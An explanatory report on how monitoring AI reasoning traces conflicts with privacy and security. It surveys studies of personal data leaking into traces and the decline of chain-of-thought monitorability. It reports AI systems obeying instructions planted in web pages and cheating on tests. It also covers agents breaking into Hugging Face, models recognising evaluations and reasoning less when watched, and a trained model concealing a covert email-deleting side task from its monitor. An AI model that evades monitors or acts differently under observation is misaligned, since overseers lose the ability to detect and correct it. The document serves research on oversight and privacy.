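# Where transparency of AI reasoning collides with privacy and security

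## What overseers need to see and what it exposes

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, has become one of the main ways to check whether an AI system behaves as intended. Overseers, meaning developers' safety staff, outside testers and government institutes, also want to see test results and the numbers a model computes internally. All of this material can contain information that someone has good reason to keep private or secret, such as a user's medical details or a technique useful to a criminal.

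An AI model's reasoning can expose private data even in a task as simple as booking a restaurant. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models as personal assistants, using invented user profiles. In one run, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was booking a table for dinner when it was asked for the user's age, which a restaurant does not normally need. The model worked this out in its trace, wrote a placeholder instead of the number, and declined to answer. After the trace had closed, it started reasoning again and wrote "The user's age is 41" before declining a second time. In another run, the trace itself contained the user's age, 34.

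A monitor (a person or, more often, a second AI model that reads traces for signs of trouble) can learn from this text that the assistant applied the right rule but slipped because it confused where its reasoning ended and its answer began. Anyone else who obtains the text learns the user's age. The text is often easy to obtain. Some systems display their traces, and Green and colleagues extracted hidden ones by adding a short instruction to the prompt.

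An age is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, like a name or a health record. Whether it is wrong for an age to appear in a trace depends on who receives it. Green and colleagues use the idea of contextual privacy, which goes back to Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 account of privacy as "contextual integrity", in which information may flow where the norms of its setting allow. A patient's medication history may go to a doctor but not to a travel site. On this view, it isn't obvious whether a safety monitor may read the diner's age, because the user gave it to an assistant and probably wasn't thinking of a monitor, or of the engineer who looks at whatever the monitor flags.

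### What a final answer leaves out

Overseers ask for reasoning traces, model internals and evaluation results because a final answer provides little evidence about the system that produced it.

A trace can show how a model reached its answer and what it was trying to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the large AI laboratories and several safety organisations, collects cases in which models cheated or obeyed instructions planted in a web page, and wrote in plain English that they were doing so. One trace reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of the model's actions would show the payment but not the reason for it. Traces can also help explain an incident afterwards. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt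 (2026) used over a thousand unredacted transcripts to infer that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, as reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

A model's internals are its weights, which are set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Interpretability methods analyse these internals to work out what the model is computing. Because activations exist whether or not the model writes anything down, they might reveal a plan that the trace omits. One simple method is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body) based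 on interviews with 25 experts, found that developers had begun to use probes in some products. More ambitious methods remained experimental.

Evaluation results cover many of a model's responses, whereas a single answer is only one. Testers give a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do, such as help with a cyberattack, or what it tends to do, such as deceive when that would be to its advantage. But models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. The reasoning trace can help testers notice this. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by UK AISI. Testers who had seen only the scores would not have known how far to discount them.

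### Why written reasoning matters now

Monitorability usually means how well a reader, human or machine, can detect a model's misbehaviour from its trace, though UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also includes evidence from actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect traces to be monitorable, one much stronger than the other.

The stronger reason is necessity, which comes from how these models are built. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information up through a stack of layers, and nothing flows back down from a later layer to an earlier one. To use a result from near the top in the earlier layers, the model has to write it out as text and read it back in. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written trace at some point. If the worst things an AI agent could do, such as sabotage or copying itself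 out of the developer's systems unnoticed, need such chains, then some of the planning has to appear where a monitor can read it.

Korbak and colleagues concede that the argument has gaps. It guarantees only that some of the reasoning is written out, and the incriminating part might not be. It also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, although models trained on human writing mostly keep using words as humans do. And some dangerous acts may take very little reasoning. The weaker reason, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Monitors catch real misbehaviour thanks to this tendency, but it can change with the next round of training.

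OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer traces were easier to monitor. The paper also tested follow-up questions to the model, such as "did you do something sketchy?". Monitors gained less from the model's reply alone than from the reply and the reasoning behind it, which shows that traces reveal things that answers leave out. The exceptions included a test of whether reasoning about flattering the user shows up in traces, where monitorability was very low.

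In December 2025, OpenAI saw no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the scale it then used, though it had evidence from only two training runs. Later evidence is less reassuring. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports the institute's own tests of models before release. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

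Two of the findings concern visible reasoning. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student around 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. This weakens the argument from necessity, since models can now complete a much longer chain of steps silently. The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still found it hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. This finding shows only that models can do this when explicitly instructed, and the institute has no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

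This second ability is awkward because privacy would benefit from it. By the standard of contextual privacy, an assistant that can reliably keep a user's age out of its reasoning is better than DeepSeek-R1 was in the restaurant example. But such an assistant may also be able to keep a plan out of its reasoning, and training that improves one ability may well improve the other.

Developers' findings agree with the institute's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the same two abilities, reasoning without a trace and controlling what a trace contains. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improves the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase the second. OpenAI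 calls these imperfect proxies but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up. In January, the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, had already warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models this way.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the interviews with experts, lists three things overseers could monitor in place of written reasoning: activations, the actions a system takes, and the messages that AI agents send one another. Monitoring actions works when a harmful act looks harmful, but otherwise gives only minimal protection. Reading activations is promising but still immature for most safety-critical purposes. Some researchers hope to train models to confess what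 they have done, but this work is at an early stage. In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor and colleagues called the reasoning trace the most informative monitoring signal at present, and judged that newer methods were not yet mature enough to make up for the erosion of existing ones. Hiding or trimming traces for the sake of privacy or secrecy would therefore weaken the best signal overseers have, at a time when it is already weakening.

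### What is at risk, and who might be reading

Privacy is at stake for two groups of people. The first is users, who put personal data into prompts and connect assistants to their inboxes and files. These data often concern somebody else, such as the friend who wrote an email. The second is people whose words or records ended up in the training data, and who may never have used the system. They can be exposed through memorisation, where a model stores specific training examples in a form that someone can recover, or through membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If the data came from a clinic, confirming that someone's record was included reveals that they were a patient there.

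Developers risk losing control of their models. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs or reasoning to give it similar abilities. This is slower than stealing the weights but requires no break-in. Reasoning traces are useful for distillation because they include the steps as well as the result.

The remaining concern is public security, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to assist with a weapon or a break-in could help others do the same. Traces can also contain credentials, such as passwords and API keys, because AI agents have to use them to access some systems.

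These interests need different protection. Masking the diner's age protects the diner's privacy, but preventing distillation takes other measures, such as a contract that forbids it. Withholding the whole trace protects all of these interests at once, at least against most readers, so outsiders can't easily judge a developer's motives. A company that cites its users' privacy may also be protecting its commercial lead, and both reasons may be sincere.

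So the question to put to every case is who sees what, and what they could do with it.

| Reader | What access makes possible | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Monitoring all traffic, investigating incidents | Keeping or reusing personal data for purposes the user never had in mind |
| User | Checking the reasoning behind an answer, reporting faults | Copying the model by distillation |
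| Outside evaluator | Testing the developer's claims independently | Losing users' data or the developer's secrets through carelessness or theft |
| Regulator | Enforcing rules, comparing developers | Building up a store of sensitive files that is worth attacking |
| Public | Judging safety claims, arguing about them | Publication reaches everybody, attackers included, and nobody can take it back |
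| Attacker | Nothing that helps oversight | Stealing personal data and credentials, finding weak points |

The rows overlap in practice. A paying user can be a competitor, and an attacker can break into an evaluator's laptop. Showing traces to more readers can also change what the traces contain. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show traces to users, who could then report problems, and declined to recommend it either way. They worried that a developer whose customers read every trace would come under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe and to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. Monitors would then learn less from it. Models may also react to being monitored. 凤凰网 reports an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

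Developers and evaluators have several ways to give one reader access and deny it to another. A developer can show users a reasoning summary, which is a shortened account of the trace, and keep the full trace for its own monitors. Redaction removes or masks part of a document or trace before someone else reads it. A secure audit environment is a controlled room or computing system where an auditor can run tests but cannot take the protected material away.

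People who test a model from outside commonly describe their level of access by colour. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the outputs, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as a reasoning trace that is hidden in the product. White-box access extends to the weights and activations, which most interpretability work requires. Each increase in access gives evaluators more ways to find faults, but also exposes more material that a careless or dishonest evaluator could lose or misuse.

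The level of access also determines whether an evaluator can detect a privacy leak. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested models that held confidential records about third parties. In 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies, the protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. A black-box tester, who sees only the final answers, would have missed these leaks.

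## Personal data in reasoning traces: what the experiments found

The restaurant booking comes from a set of 4,160 questions that Green and colleagues used to test contextual privacy. They rebuilt the set from AirGapAgent, an earlier benchmark whose makers described it but never released it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated profiles of 20 fictional American users with 26 data fields each, from name and social security number to medication, religion and favourite food. Each question contains one user's full profile, one of eight errands, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, and a request for the assistant to share a single field. The original benchmark specifies whether the assistant should share each field for each errand.

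The assistant gets a utility score, which is the percentage of appropriate fields it shares, and a privacy score, which is the percentage of questions on which it reveals nothing inappropriate. Either score alone would be easy to game. For example, an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect privacy score but a utility score of zero. Green and colleagues tested 13 models, ranging from 8 billion to over 600 billion weights. Five were ordinary language models, which they ran both with and without a request to think step by step. The other eight were reasoning models, which write a trace by default.

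They also ran the models on AgentDAM, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out tasks on simulated versions of a shopping site, Reddit and the software platform GitLab. This is closer to real use, because nobody asks for a particular personal detail and the assistant has to notice what to leave out. But a single part of the benchmark could take 18 hours on two high-end chips, so most of the findings come from the direct questions.

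Reasoning made the assistants more useful in nearly every comparison, but its effect on the privacy of their answers was mixed. On the direct questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98 per cent for privacy, while its reasoning version scored 89 per cent. On the web tasks, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 73 per cent without reasoning and 84 per cent with it.

### How much the traces held

The prompt instructed the reasoning models to keep personal details out of both their traces and their answers, and to write a placeholder instead, such as the word "name" in angle brackets. Six of the eight models used a placeholder in under 1 per cent of traces, and DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest rate, used one in 5.4 per cent. Real data from the profile appeared in 19 to 78 per cent of traces, with six of the models close to half. The two extremes were s1 and s1.1, which one team built on the same underlying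 model, so the details of training seem to matter a great deal.

These percentages cover the whole question set, including questions the assistant should have answered. They measure how often a model obeyed an instruction about its reasoning, not how often information reached someone who shouldn't have it.

Some reasoning reaches the user by accident. Green and colleagues searched final answers for phrases that typically open a trace, such as "Okay," or "I need to", and found stray reasoning, with or without personal data, in 5.55 per cent of answers on average and in 26.4 per cent for s1. Deliberate extraction worked more often. In 24.7 per cent of cases on average, the extracted reasoning contained at least one data field that they had not obtained by extracting the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. For s1.1 the rate was 49.5 per cent.

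*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* documents another way personal data can leak. Some systems keep earlier reasoning in the conversation history, where the model can read it again. In this experiment, a model first copied a person's record into its reasoning but left it out of its answer. The tester then removed the record from the prompt and asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think, an open American model, repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations, and the Swiss model Apertus 8B did so in 2 of 22. Most of the other models almost never did.

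### Why models write the data down

Green and colleagues read and labelled 200 leaks, half from traces and half from answers, to find out what caused them. The causes in traces were quite different from those in answers.

Of the leaks in traces, 74.8 per cent were plain recollection. For example, when the question mentioned the user's age, the model wrote the age down and continued reasoning. Another 16.5 per cent were recollections of several fields at once, and in 6.8 per cent the model called the user by name while reasoning. Green and colleagues compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant. The model is using the trace as working memory, and nothing in these traces suggests a decision to disclose anything.

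Leaks in the model's answers involved judgement, and the largest group, 39.8 per cent, came from misreading the situation, for example by concluding that a booking required a detail it didn't. In 15.6 per cent of cases, the model ranked the fields by sensitivity and disclosed one because others were more sensitive, such as hobbies compared with age. In 10.9 per cent, it treated whoever was asking as trustworthy. Stray reasoning accounted for 9.4 per cent, and in 7 per cent the model treated the lack of a specific prohibition as permission.

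The labels for answer leaks are a reason to keep traces readable. A tester who saw only the final answers would know that an assistant had given away a user's hobbies, but not why. The trace shows whether the assistant misunderstood the task or trusted the wrong person, and a developer would fix these faults differently. However, the sample is small, and the researchers did all the labelling themselves.

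A further experiment tested whether answers draw on the trace. The researchers put a detail such as "Female" in the prompt, then changed it to "Woman" throughout the finished trace and checked which form appeared in the answer. Most models usually used the prompt's form, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a Chinese reasoning model, relied least on their traces. The experiment covered only gender and phone numbers, but its results fit the labels. Removing personal data from a trace won't necessarily remove it from the answer, and it makes some models less useful, as Green and colleagues found when they masked traces automatically.

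Recollection alone does not explain why the models ignore an instruction against it. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, attribute this to training, which usually rewards a model for following instructions in its answers but not in its reasoning. They gave six models from the Qwen 3 and Phi 4 families a standard test with instructions that a program can check. Before any extra training, the models followed 58 to 92 per cent of the instructions in their answers and only 34 to 42 per cent in their traces. They found a similar gap in privacy. In a test where the model guards a secret behind a password, Qwen 3 14B scored 99.9 out of 100 for the privacy of its answers and 11.8 for its traces.

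On this account, leaking is one case of a general weakness, and a model that followed instructions better while reasoning would leak less.

### Whether the question causes the leak

In their direct questions, Green and colleagues always ask the model for personal data. A model deciding whether to reveal an age will naturally write about the age, so perhaps the traces leak data mainly because the experiment prompts the model to discuss it.

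This doubt applies more strongly to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026), which compared six models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3 were closed models, available only through their developers, and the other four were open. The researchers sorted 11 types of invented personal data into three levels of risk, from names and job titles up to credit card and social security numbers. They ran 100 trials per type for each model and condition, and counted a leak whenever the item reappeared in the reasoning or the answer.

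The mean leak rate was 52.3 per cent without step-by-step reasoning and 86.3 per cent with it, and every model leaked more when it reasoned. The rate rose from 17 to 64 per cent for o3 and from 92 to 99 per cent for Mixtral. Llama 3.3 leaked an email address in 1 of 100 trials without reasoning and in all 100 with it, while Claude Opus did not repeat a credit card number in either condition. Averaged over the models, reasoning runs leaked 98 per cent of the low-risk items and 55 per cent of the high-risk ones.

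The prompts asked directly for data that the user had supplied as their own within a fictional study. On the contextual view of privacy, there is little wrong with telling a user their own email address, so a leak here means only that the text repeats something that a no-repetition policy would forbid. That still matters if the text ends up in a log. The experiments don't measure how often a model would reveal a social security number unasked while doing another task.

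The two conditions also differed in how the prompts were worded. Without reasoning, the model got a fairly loose request, for instance to list any email addresses relevant to the study. In the step-by-step condition, the model was told that it had been given a particular detail, asked to recall the conversation, and given a field for the final answer. Ahrend and colleagues call this step-by-step version a hijacking prompt. Some of the 34-point difference may therefore come from the wording, but the experiment cannot isolate that effect.

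A control in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* comes closer to isolating the question's effect, and it shows that leakage depends mostly on what the user asks. The models had three people's confidential records in their prompt, as a hospital or tax office assistant might. When the user asked about opening hours, six of the seven models repeated somebody else's data in their reasoning or answer in 0 to 2 per cent of replies. When the user asked about a form deadline, those six did so in 0 to 7 per cent. The seventh, Olmo 3 7B Think, did so in 8 per cent of replies about opening hours and 32 per cent of replies about the deadline. When the user asked a yes-or-no question about another person's record, all seven models copied protected data into their reasoning in 36 to 87 per cent of cases, though their one-word answers contained none of it.

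An agent can reveal private information even when the user's request isn't about anything private. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, built 1,000 tasks in which an agent can piece together a sensitive fact that nobody requested. In their example, a user wants a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job, and includes this in a report that goes to the user's manager.

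No single record in these tasks reveals the secret, but some combination of two or more does. With reasoning switched on, four models stated or clearly implied the secret in 82.4 per cent of their traces and 81.4 per cent of their answers. In 11 per cent of the 4,000 runs, the secret appeared only in the trace, and in about 10 per cent only in the answer. The rates are high partly because the task requires every record that hints at the secret. Qiao and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates for deployed systems.

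The two experiments suggest that personal data mostly enters a trace when it is in the material the model has to work through, and usually stays out when it is only present elsewhere in the prompt. This is only mildly reassuring for real assistants, because they are built to work through people's emails, calendars and files.

### What longer reasoning does

Green and colleagues directly varied the length of reasoning in three models, using a smaller set of 640 prompts. When a model ended its reasoning too early, they deleted the closing marker and inserted a phrase such as "But, wait" to make it continue. When it reached the limit, they ended the trace.

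Lengthening the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words) made the answers about 10 percentage points more private, but the share of traces with at least one private field rose by about 12 points. Two of the models also became less useful, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, because they withheld more fields overall, including ones they should have shared. The researchers think the inserted phrases, which expressed doubt, led the models to reconsider and then refuse. If so, part of the caution comes from these interruptions, and a model that reasons at length without them might not show it.

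Ahrend and colleagues found a different pattern when they limited five models' reasoning to between zero and 1,035 tokens. The overall leak rate rose from 39 per cent with no reasoning to 57 per cent at 138 tokens and 67 per cent at 1,035. Nearly all of the rise after 138 tokens is due to o3, whose output the short limits often cut off. Without o3, the rate barely changes, from about 72 per cent at 138 tokens to 70 per cent at 1,035.

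The two results are compatible because the tests had different setups. Ahrend and colleagues put a single item in each prompt and counted it once, wherever it appeared, so later mentions could not raise the count. Green and colleagues gave the model 26 fields, so it had more chances to mention one as the trace grew. An assistant with access to an inbox is more like the second case.

Turning on reasoning has no consistent effect on how much personal data a model's answers leak. In Qiao and colleagues' tasks, it lowered the average leak rate in answers from 89 to 81 per cent. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM*, the rate fell from 55 to 42 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B but rose from 69 to 79 per cent for Apertus 8B. *Loose Lips* (2026), which measured what AI agents disclosed to one another in conversation, found more leakage from the reasoning versions of Qwen models but concluded that reasoning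 alone doesn't determine the rate. The trace is always an extra place where data can appear. When leaks in the trace are counted along with those in the answer, Qwen3 8B's rate with reasoning on is 65 per cent, higher than the 55 per cent with reasoning off.

Reasoning can also reveal a fact without repeating any data. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* includes questions whose answers a model has to work out from another person's record, such as how many years older that person is than the user. To rule out guessing, the tester asked each question about two versions of the record with different correct answers. Apertus 8B got both right in 26 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 91 per cent with it. A filter that looks for birth dates would not catch an answer that gives only the age difference.

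A refusal can reveal personal information. When asked whether somebody had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B declined to answer for 75 per cent of the people who had one and 25 per cent of those who didn't. For most of the others without a diagnosis, it answered "no". The reasoning traces show that this happened because the model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse.

### From invented people to current systems

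These experiments all use invented people, except for one test that Puerto and colleagues used, which consists of anonymised conversations between users and chatbots with the potentially private details marked. On that test, without extra training, Qwen 3 14B scored 95 out of 100 for the privacy of its answers and 18 for its traces, and Phi 4 14B scored 97 and 0.4. The gap between answers and traces therefore doesn't depend on artificial profiles. None of these studies measured how often such leaks happen in ordinary use.

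The age of the models is a bigger problem for the original results. Green and colleagues used only open models, partly because many closed ones don't expose their raw traces. Those models, which include DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, are now well out of date. Newer models have given similar results. Qiao and colleagues' paper now covers GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which revealed the secret in 90, 90 and 68 per cent of traces. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM*, from November 2026, found leaks in every model it tested with reasoning switched on, though the rates differ widely. The figures below come from 630 requests in six languages.

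| Model | Protected data in the answer (% of replies) | Protected data only in the reasoning (% of replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79 | 7 |
| Apertus 70B | 51 | 20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 | 27 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75 | 13 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0 | 49 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 3 |

A low figure in the last column can mean that a model leaks little, or that it leaks in the answer as well, as Apertus 8B does. A black-box tester would misjudge Olmo 3.1 32B Think most, because its answers expose almost no records while its reasoning exposes one in half of all replies. Google's Gemma 4 31B does best on both measures. Its low rate shows that a model can reason without leaking heavily, although it still copied protected data into its reasoning in 36 per cent of the yes-or-no questions.

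An extra instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning did not significantly reduce reasoning-only leaks in any of the seven models that received it, and for Olmo 3 7B Think they rose from 13 to 17 per cent. This matches what Green and colleagues found in 2025. It seems at odds with UK AISI's evidence of growing control over reasoning, but UK AISI tested frontier models, and these are smaller open ones.

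There is little evidence about the traces of the leading closed models. Ahrend and colleagues included o3, but in 35 per cent of cases it returned a notice that it could not share its internal reasoning. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested agents built on models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 on 936 tasks, and found that they leaked relatively little while completing most of their tasks. Leakage rose when the agents repeated the tasks, and the same model leaked more under some agent software than under other software. These results cover what the agents disclosed during a task, not what they wrote while thinking. Qiao and colleagues tested the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but had to leave it out of their comparison of traces, because only OpenAI and those it gives access can read the model's traces.

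## Removing personal data from reasoning, and what a monitor loses

Developers can keep personal data from a trace's readers by changing how the model reasons, so that it writes less of the data down, or by masking a copy of the trace before anybody reads it. Changing the reasoning also protects against accidental leaks and extraction, because the trace contains less personal data. But a monitor can't recover a detail from the trace if the model never wrote it down, whereas a developer who masks a copy still has the original.

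### Changing how the model reasons

Green and colleagues tried a simple intervention called RANA, short for "reason, anonymise, answer". The model first completes its reasoning trace as usual. A detector built on GPT-4o-mini then searches the trace for personal data and replaces each item with a placeholder. The model writes its answer from the edited trace.

Across eight models, RANA raised the privacy of answers by an average of 3.13 percentage points and lowered their utility by 8.13 points. The trade-off varied widely between models. s1.1 gained 10 points of privacy and lost 3 of utility, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 gained 3 and lost 15. QwQ, s1 and DeepSeek-R1 gained no privacy. This is unsurprising for QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, because their answers rely least on the trace. Green and colleagues believe that placeholders make the other models more cautious in general,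 so their answers also omit details they should include.

A better detector would not eliminate the loss of utility. Puerto and colleagues ran RANA on two test sets in which the private details were already marked, so it could find every one. Privacy scores rose to between 87 and 100 out of 100, but utility still fell in 8 of 12 comparisons.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its text. In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) recorded three models' activations at the last token of each prompt and sorted them by whether the trace that followed leaked personal data. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction associated with leaking. On a new prompt, SALT pushes the activations away from that direction, only at the last token and only in the final layer. It requires no retraining, and the developer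 can adjust how strong the push is.

Batra and colleagues tested SALT on 2,912 of the questions that Green and colleagues had published. The share of QwQ's traces that leaked fell from 72.7 to 59.5 per cent, and the model's utility score rose slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's leak rate fell from 38.5 to 31.6 per cent, but its utility score also fell, from 75.8 to 71.0. The third model, a very small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored only about 11 for utility, so its low leak rate means little. SALT reduces exposure, but more than half of QwQ's traces still leaked, so a developer would have to keep treating them as personal data.

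Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can have a larger effect. In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) generated 350 medical and financial examples whose traces discuss kinds of data without repeating the data. In one trace, the model notes that the user wants a patient's home address and insurance number, that both are protected, and that it should refuse. They compared training on these examples with a long prompt telling the model to replace all personal data with placeholders, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the privacy of the traces out of 100.

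| Model | No intervention | Fine-tuning | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Phi-4 | 85 | 90 | 99 |
| QwQ-32B | 78 | 82 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 | 92 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 60 | 83 | 80 |

Utility never fell by more than 3.3 points. Das and colleagues conclude that stronger models need only a good prompt, but their other main measure, the share of each trace that consists of personal data, casts doubt on this. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, that share was 5 per cent at first, almost nothing after fine-tuning, and 5.8 per cent with the prompt. The earlier finding that models mostly ignore privacy instructions while reasoning fits these shares better than it fits the GPT-4o-mini scores.

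Puerto and colleagues improved privacy by up to 51.9 points without using any privacy examples. They trained models to follow instructions about the format and style of their reasoning, such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein, then tested whether the models would also follow privacy instructions. Their method loads one small set of extra weights while the model reasons and another while it answers. On the test with a password-protected secret, the privacy score of Qwen 3 14B's traces rose from 11.8 to 90 out of 100. However, the model also solved fewer mathematics problems, falling from 45 to 28 per cent, and the smallest model, Qwen 3 1.7B, became less private on the password test.

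### Whether discretion teaches concealment

OpenAI considers it good that models struggle to control what their reasoning traces contain, the weakness that Puerto and colleagues were trying to fix. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tests this ability, called controllability, on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lower-case letters. The 13 models complied in between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of traces. They often kept breaking the instruction even after writing in the trace that they were doing so.

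OpenAI argues that a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning trace on request probably can't keep a plan out of it either. Privacy researchers, however, want models that can keep things out of the trace on request.

OpenAI doesn't know why controllability is low or whether it will stay low, and there are signs that it won't. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026), working with the AI evaluator METR, fine-tuned four open models on just 240 examples of following instructions while reasoning, and average compliance on OpenAI's test rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. They also point out that compliance rose from 2.6 per cent for GPT-5 to 15.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI seemed unsure why.

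Some of the low scores may also reflect habit rather than inability. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that Qwen3 32B almost always starts its reasoning with "Okay", which immediately breaks an instruction to write in capitals or in Spanish. When they blocked its usual openings, average compliance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. This helped much less with instructions to leave information out, the ability that privacy and concealment both need.

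In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether training a model to control its reasoning damages monitoring. They trained an open model to write its mathematical reasoning in the voices of different characters, using examples that contained nothing about monitors or hiding. They then gave the model a main task and a covert side task, and asked a monitor to find signs of the side task in the trace. Their score multiplies the share of side tasks the monitor catches by the share of innocent traces it clears, so 1 is perfect.

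The score fell from 0.94 before the training to 0.68 afterwards, even when nobody had told the model to hide anything. When the researchers did tell it to hide things, the score was 0.22. In one test with a larger model, an agent arranged for emails to be covertly deleted but mentioned only the main task in its reasoning.

This is a concern for privacy research because Puerto and colleagues also trained their models on reasoning rewritten in characters' voices. Their training was much smaller in scale and gave the models less control. They measured privacy, obedience and utility but not monitorability, so it isn't known whether their models became harder to monitor, though Yong and colleagues' result is a good reason to check.

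Some evidence points the other way. When Yong and colleagues told the trained model to write out any hidden objective, monitorability recovered substantially, and on one test it was higher than before the training. Side tasks that the model could not complete without written reasoning also remained easier to catch. But an instruction to disclose works only if the model obeys it, so it offers less protection against a model with its own reasons to hide something.

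Only some kinds of control over reasoning seem to go with worse monitoring. Across 12 models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that skill at leaving words out was largely separate from skill at adding or restyling text. On a physics test, models that were better at omitting a given word tended to be harder to monitor (a correlation of −0.55), while models that were better at adding or restyling text tended to be easier to monitor. Other tests showed weaker or different patterns, and 12 models are too few to establish much.

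The choice of training method probably also matters. Das and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to penalise leaks as a next step. Puerto and colleagues deliberately avoided reinforcement learning, citing a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which models trained to satisfy a monitor of their reasoning could learn to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI says it is committed to putting no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models.

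The experiments suggest that training for discretion can give a model some ability to conceal. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, it also made the model less forthcoming by default. None of the experiments used a model trained specifically for privacy. A developer that wants such a model could at least train it to write placeholders, so that a monitor can tell something is missing, and measure monitorability before and after the training.

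### Masking a copy

Masking a copy avoids this risk as long as the masked traces don't go back into training. The model still reasons and answers from the original text, so its answers are no less useful. How well the copy protects people depends on how well the filter finds personal data.

Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of filter on the output of their six models, using two different models as the judge.

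| Filter | How it finds personal data | Recall (%) | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Looks for telltale shapes, such as an "@" sign or 12 to 19 digits | 41 | 0.63 |
| Word-based classifier | Uses word statistics learned from 2,220 examples | 32 | 0.31 |
| Entity recogniser (GLiNER2) | Uses a small language model that labels names, dates and similar items | 56 | 0.84 |
| Model as judge (o4-mini) | Asks a general language model whether the text leaks | 49 | 0.68 |
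| Model as judge (Claude Opus) | Asks a general language model whether the text leaks | 85 | 0.74 |

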